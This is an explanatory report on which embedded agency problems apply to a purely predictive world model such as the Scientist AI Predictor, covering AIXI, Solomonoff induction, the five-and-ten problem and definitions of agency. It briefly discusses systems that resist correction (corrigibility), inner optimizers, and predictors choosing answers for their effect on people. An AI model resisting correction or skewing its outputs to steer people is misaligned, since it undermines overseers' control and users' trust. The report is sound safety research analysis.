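# Which embedded agency problems apply to a purely predictive world model

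## What are the four embedded agency problems, and what is a purely predictive world model?

Embedded agency is the study of how an agent can reason and act well when it is part of the world it reasons about. The standard theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from its environment, with only actions and observations passing between them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise without this separation. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had covered the same material in a series of illustrated posts that opened with *Embedded Agents* (2018). According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, they substantially revised every version in August 2020.

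A purely predictive world model, or predictor for short, takes a query, returns a probability, and does nothing else. A weather model that outputs the chance of rain tomorrow is a narrow example; a general predictor would take nearly any question about the world. The computer that runs a predictor is part of the world it predicts, and people act on its answers. Embedded agency problems may therefore apply to it, even though it chooses no actions and much of the list seems irrelevant at first.

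### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain the difference between the two kinds of agent. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what each input would do in any given game. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic".

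"Embedded Agency" uses the example of Emmy, an agent who is part of the real world she acts in, to identify four properties of an embedded agent. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Each property leads to one group of open problems.

Decision theory is the group of problems about how to choose well when the choice is itself part of the situation. Alexei chooses by trying out inputs in his head and picking the one with the best result. Emmy can't do this because she has no function to try inputs on. Her action is a fact about the environment, and since she will only ever take one, it is unclear what it means for some other action to have been worse.

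Emmy's head is also smaller than the world. Bayesian reasoning, the usual method of learning from evidence, starts with many complete hypotheses about the world and rules out those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot store even one. The problem of building good models of a world too big to fit inside the modeller is called embedded world-models.

Emmy can also improve herself, either by changing her own workings or by building a more intelligent successor, and she wants the result to keep serving her original goals. Robust delegation is the general case, in which a less capable agent hands work to a more capable system and needs to trust it. Demski and Garrabrant count building a powerful tool as an instance, so the problem also applies to people who build or rely on a predictor.

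Finally, subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping the parts of a system like Emmy from working against the whole. If she wants to save the world and sets up a subprocess whose only job is to make money, the subprocess may come up with plans that make money but wreck the world. This kind of conflict can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough space of candidates finds one that itself pursues a goal.

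Demski and Garrabrant point out that the four properties overlap. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where the agent's outputs end. They also state all four problems for an agent that, like Emmy, has goals. Whether the problems depend on that assumption is a separate question.

### What is left of an agent without its choices

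AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent due to Marcus Hutter, makes the difference between acting and predicting exact. Demski and Garrabrant use it as their formal picture of Alexei. At step $k$, out of $m$ steps in all, AIXI takes this action:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

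The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that represents one guess at what the environment is. The machine $U$ runs the program on the agent's actions $a$ and produces observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum adds the weights of all the programs that would produce a given history. Each program's weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights act as a prior, the probabilities a reasoner starts with before seeing any evidence. As observations come in, programs that would have produced something else drop out. The weights of the remaining programs, rescaled to add up to one, are the posterior, the probabilities after the evidence.

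Everything further left in the formula is for choosing actions that maximize reward. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come, the sums average that total over what the environment might send back, and each maximum selects the action with the highest average total. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent can base its later actions on what it has seen by then.

Now delete the maxima and the rewards. The actions no longer have a job, so they can go too, and what remains is a weight for every possible sequence of observations:

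$$M(o_1\ldots o_m)=\sum_{q:\,U(q)\text{ begins with }o_1\ldots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Solomonoff induction predicts the next observation by considering all the programs that fit the data so far and comparing the total weight of those that continue one way with the total weight of those that continue another way. It is named after Ray Solomonoff, whose 1964 work is the usual reference for a prior that favours short descriptions. For example, suppose that only two programs fit the data, a 10-bit program that outputs a 1 next and a 13-bit program that outputs a 0. The shorter program has $2^3 = 8$ times the weight, so the prediction is a 1 with probability 8/9 and a 0 with probability 1/9.

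*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure in words, for theories that give probabilities rather than certainties. A theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, which is the probability of the data under that theory. A prediction is the average of all the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.

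The predictor's formula has neither AIXI's maximum nor its rewards, so it has no place for a preference. In AIXI, negating every reward would make the agent seek what it used to avoid, without changing its prior over programs. If actions were added back to the predictor's formula as inputs supplied by someone else, the formula would give the likely results of each action but would still select none of them.

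Bengio and his co-authors use a notion of agency that is broader than the maximum in a formula and more useful for real systems. On their account, agency comes in degrees and depends on intelligence, the means of affecting the world ("affordances"), and goal-directedness. By goal-directedness they mean preferring one outcome to another when the evidence does not distinguish between them. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to give the observed labels a high probability is not goal-directed on their account, but it becomes goal-directed if its designers give one class double weight. A predictor can therefore be very intelligent and still have little agency.

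Removing the maximum still leaves the reasoner outside its world. Solomonoff induction sums over every program, which no computer can do, so like AIXI it is outside the computable worlds it predicts. Whether a system acts or only predicts is a separate question from whether it is inside its world. Emmy is inside its world and acts. Any predictor that anyone could build would also have to be inside its world, but that case has had much less attention than Emmy's.

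### The Scientist AI Predictor

The most detailed proposal for such a system is the Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors. Their 2025 paper laid out the plan without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave definitions and a formal argument for the design's central component, the Predictor.

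The Predictor is a function $Q$ that takes a query $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a statement and $x$ is the context to take as given, and outputs a number $Q(y \mid x)$ between 0 and 1. For example, $y$ might be "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The function is stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query and it has no memory of earlier ones.

The number is an estimate of a posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues write the prior as $P_0$, the dataset of $n$ records as $D_n$, and the posterior as

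$$P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot \mid D_n).$$

The hypotheses under the prior are causal models, meaning programs that specify, for each statement, which other statements its truth depends on and how. The prior is meant to be broad, for instance by favouring short descriptions, so the target is fairly similar to Solomonoff's. Nobody can compute $P_n$ exactly, so training adjusts a neural network to reduce an error measure that reaches zero only when $Q$ agrees with $P_n$ on every query. The dataset stays fixed during a training run, and no training signal may depend on what happens when the system releases its answers. This condition is called consequence-invariance in the 2026 paper, and the paper's safety theorem relies on it.

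Ordinary language models learn from raw text, in which true and false sentences look alike. In the Scientist AI design, software first rewrites the raw sources as records, each marked as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said a particular thing at a particular time. The 2026 paper's example is a line from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ saying that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. From this record, the Predictor takes as given only that the Society stated this in 2025. Whether the Earth is accelerating upward is a hidden variable, whose probability has to come from all the other evidence. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues,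 published by Bengio's organisation LawZero, describes a hypothetical internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would come to repeat the sentence, while one trained on marked records would mostly learn about the people who post it.

This lets a user ask either how probable it is that a certain author would write a sentence or how probable it is that the sentence is true. The second question is the one that matters for a world model, but it is harder to train a model to answer because the data seldom contain the answer outside mathematics and measurement. Bengio and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the second question will keep its intended meaning where the data lack the answer, and they list this among the assumptions that an implementation would have to test.

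A second learned component, the Explainer, helps with hard queries by generating a small set of further statements that may bear on the answer, such as the steps of a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over several such sets to get its final probability. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed something, the Explainer has to include the statement that the claim is true. Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and they require strict neutrality only of the estimator. They reason that a misleading argument from the generator does little harm as long as the estimator evaluates it fairly.

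Queries can also contain interventions. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, whereas an observation only reveals that X has that value. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing its needle down by hand provides no evidence about the weather. Releasing a predictor's answer is an event with effects, so Bengio and colleagues give each released answer its own variable, $\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x)$, separate from the estimate $Q(y \mid x)$. They require the Predictor to handle queries about what would follow if the system released the number $q$. Such an intervention may change the probabilities of future events but not those of past ones.

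Around the Predictor sits ordinary software, the scaffold, which decides which queries to send and which answers to release. Part of its work is to apply a guardrail. For a harmful event $H$ that the designers have specified, and a description $c$ of the circumstances, the guardrail compares two of the Predictor's own estimates:

$$\Delta=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,\ \text{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y\mid x)=q)\big)-\operatorname{logit}Q\big(H\mid c,\ \text{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y\mid x)=\text{no prediction})\big)\Big]_+$$

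The logit of a probability $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $p/(1-p)$, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. The scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. For example, if the estimated probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 when the system stays silent and 2 in 1,000 when it answers, $\Delta$ is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. Any doubling of the odds gives the same value, so the rule depends on how much an answer multiplies the odds of harm, regardless of how high they were to begin with. It also assumes that silence is the safe option, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not true everywhere.

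"Predictive" thus describes $Q$, but not necessarily the system around it. A scaffold may call both the Predictor and an AI agent, and the combination can then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such combinations for later work.

All of this is a design with a theoretical argument for it. The 2026 paper states what marking the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and leaves most empirical testing to future work. Fornasiere and colleagues say that building the system is "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scale.

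Bengio and colleagues are aware that their Predictor is embedded, like Emmy. At the start of their formal treatment, they cite Demski and Garrabrant for the difficulties that arise because "the predictor is itself a part of the world". One difficulty arises immediately, in specifying which statements users may ask about. A released answer is a fact about the world, so users can ask about it, then about the answer to that question, and so on. The paper handles this regress by building the language in layers, starting with basic statements, adding statements about the released answers to questions about those, and repeating that step without end.

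The Predictor shares only some of Emmy's properties. Like her, it is far smaller than the world and runs on hardware made of the same matter as the rest of it. Its input and output are narrow, much like Alexei's, but its output enters the world it describes. Unlike Emmy, it does not rewrite itself, so developers who want a better Predictor have to collect more data and train it again.

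## Do the four problems assume an agent with goals?

Demski and Garrabrant list 24 problems in four groups, and many of them would remain for a reasoner that had no goals and never had to choose. Most of the problems come from four premises: the reasoner is smaller than the world, it is a part of the world that others can model, it has to choose, and it has a goal.

The table lists the premises each problem depends on. Choosing requires some way to rank the options, so the table lists "goal" as a separate premise only where the difficulty concerns the goal itself, such as stating it or passing it on. Demski and Garrabrant do not assign premises to their problems, so the assignments are this report's, and some are debatable.

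| Group | Problem | The difficulty | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Action counterfactuals | Working out what would follow from an action that one will not take | part of the world, choosing |
| | Logical counterfactuals | Doing so when one can prove that one will not take it | part of the world, choosing |
| | Newcomblike problems | Choosing when the world contains copies or good predictions of oneself | part of the world, choosing |
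| | Reasoning about other agents | Predicting others who may be predicting oneself | part of the world |
| | Extortion | Responding to threats from others who can foresee the response | part of the world, choosing, goal |
| | Coordination | Making choices that fit together with other agents' choices | part of the world, choosing |
| | Logical updatelessness | Committing in advance to good responses without being able to foresee every situation | smaller, choosing |
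| Embedded world-models | Realizability | Learning when the true world is not among one's hypotheses | smaller |
| | Logical uncertainty | Reasoning without knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs | smaller |
| | High-level models | Describing the world in terms of tables and chairs | smaller |
| | Multi-level models | Moving between models that differ in detail | smaller |
| | Ontological crises | Finding that a better model has no place for things in one's old model, or for things one values | smaller; also goal, where values are involved |
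| | Naturalized induction | Learning a model of the world that includes oneself | part of the world |
| | Anthropic reasoning | Allowing for the number of copies of oneself | part of the world |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection | Trusting a more intelligent system with one's goals without being able to predict its actions | smaller, goal |
| | Tiling | Making sure that one's future selves keep one's goals | part of the world, goal |
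| | Goodhart's law | Optimising a measure that then stops tracking what one wants | choosing, goal |
| | Value loading | Conveying goals that one cannot fully state | goal |
| | Corrigibility | Getting a system to accept changes that its own goals give it a reason to resist | goal |
| | Informed oversight | Checking the work of a more capable system | smaller |
| Subsystem alignment | Benign induction | Learning from data without creating hostile subsystems | smaller |
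| | Benign optimization | Searching for solutions without creating hostile subsystems | smaller |
| | Transparency | Understanding what a system's parts are doing | smaller |
| | Inner optimizers | Finding, by search, a solution that itself searches for something else | smaller |

Twelve of the 24 problems need neither choosing nor a goal, eleven need at least one of them, and ontological crises can arise with or without them. The totals depend on how finely the list is split, but the difference between groups is large. Six of the seven decision problems need a chooser, while six of the seven world-model problems need only a limited reasoner inside its world.

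In robust delegation, the goal usually belongs to whoever hands over the work. Someone who builds a forecasting tool has goals even if the tool has none. Corrigibility is the exception, because a system has no reason to resist changes unless it has goals of its own.

Demski and Garrabrant trace the problems of subsystem alignment to search. A problem-solver splits a task into parts as far as it can, then has to try out candidates, some of which may pursue objectives of their own. The search needs a standard for judging candidates, but the system running it doesn't need goals about the outside world. Their example is evolution, which selected organisms for reproduction and produced animals that want many other things.

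### The argument that no action means no problem

There is a short argument for dropping the whole list when the system is a predictor:

1. The four problems are about optimising the world from inside it.
2. A predictor does not optimise.
3. So the problems do not arise for a predictor.

The first premise is false for at least one of the four groups, though it has some support in the survey. Demski and Garrabrant begin by asking what it is to optimise realistic goals in physical environments, but their closing summary is broader. They describe embedded world-models as being about "how to think at all" and decision theory as being about how to act. They then put the gaps in order. We don't know how to think about an environment larger than ourselves. If we did, we still wouldn't know how to think about the consequences of our actions in it. After that come how to think about what we want and,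 finally, how to reliably produce actions that achieve it. The first gap involves neither action nor desire, and a predictor has to think about a world larger than itself just as Emmy does.

Removing action leaves part of the decision problems in place and takes away part of the world-model problems, so each problem needs its own examination. Demski and Garrabrant introduce action counterfactuals as an instance of a wider question, how to evaluate hypotheticals such as the sun suddenly going out, and people will put hypotheticals like that to a predictor too. Conversely, part of the realizability problem depends on action. AIXI has a guarantee for its predictions that does not require the true world to be among its hypotheses, but the known guarantees for its actions do require this.

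Demski and Garrabrant think that the basic concepts of rational agency are wrong for anything inside its environment, and that developers who rely on those concepts will struggle to understand what they build. They are not predicting that real systems will be bad at counterfactuals or at modelling the world. A predictor could therefore do well on every test and still raise the world-model problems, because nobody would have a sound theory of why anyone should trust its answers outside those tests.

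### Three places where optimisation can happen

Whether a predictor optimises depends on the definition of optimisation. Demski and Garrabrant count any algorithm that does significant computational work to find something that scores highly on some objective. By this standard, a predictor's training, its computation of an answer, and people's use of its answers can all involve optimisation.

Training searches through possible settings of a neural network for one with a low error. For the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues also ban using feedback from released answers to choose between saved versions of the network, which developers may compare only on the fixed data. These rules may or may not be enough to stop training from rewarding influence on the world, but they do mean that the score does not itself measure how well the world is going.

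Computing an answer sometimes involves a search. In the faster of the design's two modes, the network turns a query into a number in one pass, which Bengio and colleagues liken to quick, intuitive human thinking. The slower mode uses the Explainer, which searches for support for an answer, such as a good proof sketch. This search does not compare what would happen if different answers were released.

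Optimisation over the world enters most easily when someone uses the answers. A user who asks for the likely results of a hundred plans and adopts the best one has optimised, with the predictor doing most of the computation. The scaffold also selects, because it withholds some answers and may choose the safer one when several different answers would each be correct if released. Bengio and colleagues accept this provided the scaffold's criteria are explicit and open to audit. They aim to keep whatever agency the system needs in code that people can read.

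The second premise is therefore false as stated. It is more plausible that a predictor does not select its answers for their effects on the world. But this narrower premise supports only the conclusion that the predictor itself avoids problems that come from selecting outputs for their effects. The argument does not rule out problems that come from being smaller than the world or part of it, or subsystem alignment problems, which can arise from the search in training alone.

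### Two definitions of agency

Applying even the narrower premise requires a test for when a system selects its outputs for their effects. Definitions of agency provide conflicting tests for this.

Under the three-part account introduced earlier, a system is agentic to the extent that it combines intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate affordances by comparing a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model with internet access, which can send emails and run code. They hold that removing any one of the three properties substantially reduces the risk. Bengio and colleagues call their 2025 design non-agentic because it lacks affordances and goal-directedness.

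On this account, agency depends partly on a system's surroundings. A probability changes very little if it sits in an unread log file, but it may change a great deal if a central banker reads it. Goal-directedness can also come from outside the system. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text has no goals as a predictor, but the software around it can easily give it some.

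*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a causal definition of agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse on the middle square of three, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left instead.

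The formal definition adds that this adaptation must disappear when the choice no longer has any effect. This condition matters for predictors, which can look like agents because their answers also change when the effect of those answers changes. Suppose people start to withdraw their savings whenever a forecast says that a bank will fail. A good predictor with data on this will raise its estimate of the probability that the bank fails if the system publishes such a forecast. It would give the same new estimate even if nobody could read its output, so it is only reporting the effect. A system that skewed its forecasts to cause or prevent the withdrawals would have no reason to do so in that case.

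The result also depends on whether we count the process that made the system as part of it. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that in most reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the training process is an agent but the trained policy, once frozen, generally is not. A frozen predictor is not an agent by this test either, but that is little reassurance, because the test gives the same result for a frozen chess engine, which is goal-directed on the three-part account.

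Including the training process makes the test more demanding. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward from each action and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic's score is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is the reward it predicted for the chosen action and $R$ is the reward that followed. The critic outputs only predictions, and its only objective is accuracy, yet on their analysis it counts as a decision-maker.

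A model of this system that leaves out the actor's agency suggests that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider that a mistake, because the critic and the actor together are trying to influence both. The critic's numbers affect which reward arrives, and that reward affects the critic's score. In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor's answers cannot affect its score in this way if the dataset is fixed before training starts. On the causal definition, the Predictor together with its training may still count as a decision-maker whose objective is accuracy on the dataset, but that alone would not make it an agent that tries to influence later events.

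Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. One therefore cannot say whether the predictor is an agent without first specifying whether the system includes its training, its scaffold and its users.

### The chess classifier

Critics of the three-part account object to it using its own chess example. Suppose a classifier is trained to rate chess moves by quality. If someone relabels its top-rated output as a "move", the classifier becomes a chess player, though the network hasn't changed. Similarly, a language model carrying out a plan is still only predicting the next piece of text. The critics argue that if the same system is an agent under one description and not under another, we learn little from the harmless description.

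The best reply is that what determines the output matters more than the label. Suppose a user announces that he will always play the lowest-rated move. The classifier rates the moves as before, and he loses. A program trained to make this user win would learn to give good moves the lowest ratings. Its outputs depend on what he will do with them, unlike the classifier's, and relabelling them doesn't change this. The difference also matters for safety, because people can take precautions against a bad answer from the classifier, but a program that selects its outputs for their results may select ones that get around the precautions.

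The reply depends on how the classifier learned. If its developers let several versions play and kept the one that won most often, they would be selecting it for results. The reply also assumes that the user's response does not affect whether the answer is true. That assumption is reasonable for ratings of chess moves, but not for forecasts that help cause or prevent what they predict.

The critics are still right about a classifier combined with the rule "play the top-rated move". That combination is a chess player. The rule selects the move, and the goal comes from the meaning of "quality", since a good chess move is one that helps to win. An opponent who can predict this player's moves can exploit them, even if nobody trained any part of the player to play.

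## Which decision problems disappear when the system chooses no action?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem, like the chess player built from a classifier, acts on a rule for choosing. Its rule is to take the action with the best proven result, which leads it to an obviously bad choice without any error in its logic. A predictor has no rule for choosing actions, so it can't fail in that way. But some of the same reasoning can still mislead a predictor when someone asks about an action that nobody will take.

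### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant model this with two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe program, U, outputs the amount the agent takes. The agent program, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5, U outputs $x$, and if A returns 10, U outputs $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

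One would expect it to return 10. But if the search is long enough, it always returns 5, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, for some sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P itself. With $\Box P$ for "P is provable":

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, U outputs 5, and if A returns 10, U outputs 0". The argument then runs as follows:

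1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search will eventually find the proof.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
4. U therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
5. The agent does not return 10. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. So if P is provable, P is true.

The formal system can carry out all six steps itself. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its claim that taking the ten dollars yields nothing is true only because the agent never takes them. Further thinking doesn't help the agent, since the proof contains no logical error.

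Step 3 depends on the agent's rule for choosing. Suppose a predictor runs the same search about another program and prints the result, which that program never reads. A proof of P then doesn't make anyone take the five dollars, so the argument fails at step 3. If the other program takes the ten, P is false, and a sound search will not find a proof of it.

The same step can also help an agent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When this program plays against a copy of itself, both copies find the proof and cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. Here too, the proof's conclusion is true only because the program acts on the proof.

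An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into a division by zero. The probability of a result B given an action A is

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)},$$

and if the agent is certain that it will not take the action, this is 0/0. Giving the agent a little doubt about its own behaviour avoids the zero but can produce a different mistake. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it is probably broken, so going right looks terrible whatever lies in that direction. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a case like this to show how conditioning can make the worse action look like the best one.

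A predictor does not compare its own possible actions, so neither mistake can make it act badly. But step 5, in which a false condition implies anything, can occur even when the system chooses no action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs Low, in a setting where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. A proof search can find a proof that Medium would yield 3, because the program never outputs Medium.

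An agent can be safer from this error than a predictor. Consider an agent that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to one. If it could prove that it would not take some action, it could also prove that this action gives the best payoff. It would then take the action, contradicting the first proof, so no such proof exists. A predictor that evaluates someone else's program does not have this protection.

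### Copies, threats and a card game

In Newcomb-like problems, something in the world copies or predicts the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a variant of five-and-ten in which the agent gets a reward for taking the ten and a much bigger reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

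Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, holds the other copy's action fixed. If that copy cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $2p+1$, so defecting is better under this theory. Soares and Fallenstein object that identical programs give identical outputs, so either both copies get 2 or both get 1, which makes cooperating better. Many decision theorists disagree. A predictor can report that the copies will act alike and what each combination of actions is worth, and leave the ranking of options to whoever has to choose.

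A predictor may still create problems of this kind for other agents. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer whose computer virus will cost an agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer reads the agent's source code and releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, but an agent known to refuse would never face the threat. Someone with a good general predictor could use it to predict whether a company would pay.

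Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that would have looked best before the latest observation. An agent makes an updateless choice if it refuses to pay because refusal is the better policy, even when paying has become cheaper. Demski and Garrabrant explain the theory with a two-player game in which one player is a pure predictor.

Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is High. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars in either case. Bob loses $p^2$ dollars if the card is Low and $(1-p)^2$ if it is High. If Bob's true belief is $b$, his expected loss is

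$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2,$$

which is smallest when $p=b$. The rule is therefore a proper scoring rule, one under which Bob does best by stating what he believes.

Alice has the harder task. If she draws Low and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows Low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws High, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Before the draw she would want to commit to hiding the card, although once she has seen a Low card she would rather show it.

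Bob has no such conflict. He needs to know how Alice thinks, because a hidden card has a probability of 1/2 of being High if she always hides her card, and 1 if she shows her Low cards. In both cases, he does best by stating his belief. Of the seven decision problems in the survey, he still faces only reasoning about other agents.

This assumes that Bob takes Alice's behaviour as given. If he could announce beforehand that he will say 1 whenever she hides her card, hiding a Low card would cost her a dollar, so she would show it. Bob would then know every card and lose nothing, instead of the 25 cents a game he loses when she always hides. He would be choosing his answers for their effect on her, which a proper scoring rule does not prevent.

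### "What would happen if they did X?"

Suppose someone asks a predictor how likely a recession is if the central bank cuts interest rates sharply next month. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.01 to the cut and 0.02 to a financial crisis. Central banks make such cuts mostly in response to crises, so the probability of a crisis given a cut is 0.8. With a cut, the probability of a recession is 0.7 in a crisis and 0.2 otherwise.

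If the question is how likely a recession is on learning that the bank has cut rates, the answer is

$$P(\text{recession}\mid\text{cut})=0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.60.$$

If the question is how likely a recession would be if the bank cut rates regardless of whether there was a crisis, the answer is

$$P(\text{recession}\mid\text{do(cut)})=0.02\times0.7+0.98\times0.2=0.21.$$

The second calculation uses an intervention. Soares and Fallenstein describe the standard procedure as finding the action in a causal graph, removing the links from its causes, setting its value and working out what follows. Removing the link from crisis to cut leaves the probability of a crisis at 0.02.

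Both answers are correct. An investor who hears that the bank has cut rates needs 0.60, while someone who wants to know what a cut would do needs 0.21. The answers differ because the query leaves out a cause of the cut, the crisis. If the query includes whether there is a crisis, both methods give the same answer, 0.7 with a crisis and 0.2 without one. The difference tends to be large for actions that people almost never take, as in the cosmic ray example, because something unusual has usually happened first.

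Answers about rare actions are also hard to check. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows this for a logical inductor, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market of traders. A rich trader bets that taking the ten would pay badly. The agent relies on the market price and takes the five, which voids the bet, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet again.

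A predictor does not act on its own forecasts, but its users may. If it wrongly forecasts that a disaster would follow a rate cut, and the central bank therefore never cuts rates, nobody will discover the mistake. The guardrail in the Scientist AI design could have the same problem, because an answer it withholds by mistake never produces evidence that it was safe. But the guardrail releases any answer that it wrongly rates as safe, and Bengio and colleagues allow records of that answer's effects to enter the dataset for a later training run.

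An agent can get evidence about unusual actions by occasionally taking one at random. A predictor would need other people to run the experiment. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even then, a random action may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Their example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer may not foresee a theft committed on a random impulse, but an applicant with a policy of stealing won't get the job. Similarly, random rate cuts would give evidence about surprise cuts, but not about cuts that everyone expects.

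### Who decides which question was meant

The English phrase "if they do X" can describe either an observation or an intervention. The Scientist AI design distinguishes the two by marking interventions with do(). Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the Predictor this notation with examples generated from parts of causal models, but they have not yet included it in their formal query language. Their explicit requirement covers only interventions on the system's own released answers. For other questions, the user or the scaffold has to decide whether to write do(), and even a perfect predictor cannot correct a wrong decision.

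People already disagree about this in the case of prediction markets. Futarchy is a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to make decisions using markets in which bets are void unless the decision is made. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that prices in these markets don't measure a decision's effect, a problem that *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had raised in 2015. Suppose firing Elon Musk would slightly raise Tesla's share price, but there are rumours that the chair of the board wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumours would look true, and she might go on to damage the company. The price conditional on a firing could then be low even though the firing would help. Hanson replied that the bets and the decision should use the same conditional, but he didn't say which one.

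Dynomight also gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The mistake this example warns against can also happen without a market. Suppose a committee will test coin B and flip it only if it always lands heads. The correct prediction for the probability of heads, given that the committee flips B, is 1. A user who relies on that prediction and flips B without testing it has only a 59% chance of heads, compared with 60% for A.

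Asking only interventional questions does not solve the problem either. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, intervening on one program leaves the other unchanged, so causal decision theory recommends defection. Conditioning on one program's choice instead predicts that the other will match it. A predictor can supply both predictions, but the user still needs a decision theory to choose between them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) handles such cases by stating explicitly how the agents' policies may be related, instead of assuming that the others stay the same when one changes. Under this approach, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two firms that run the same pricing software are in a roughly similar position. A forecast of what happens if one changes its prices depends on whether the software changes for both.

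### When X is impossible

Conditioning gives no answer when the supposition contradicts the data. Bengio and colleagues state that their posterior is uniquely defined when the condition and the dataset together have a positive prior probability. "What if the bank had cut rates last March?" fails this test if the dataset records that the bank did not cut them. An intervention can often answer the question, because it changes one event in a causal model instead of selecting worlds in which the event happened.

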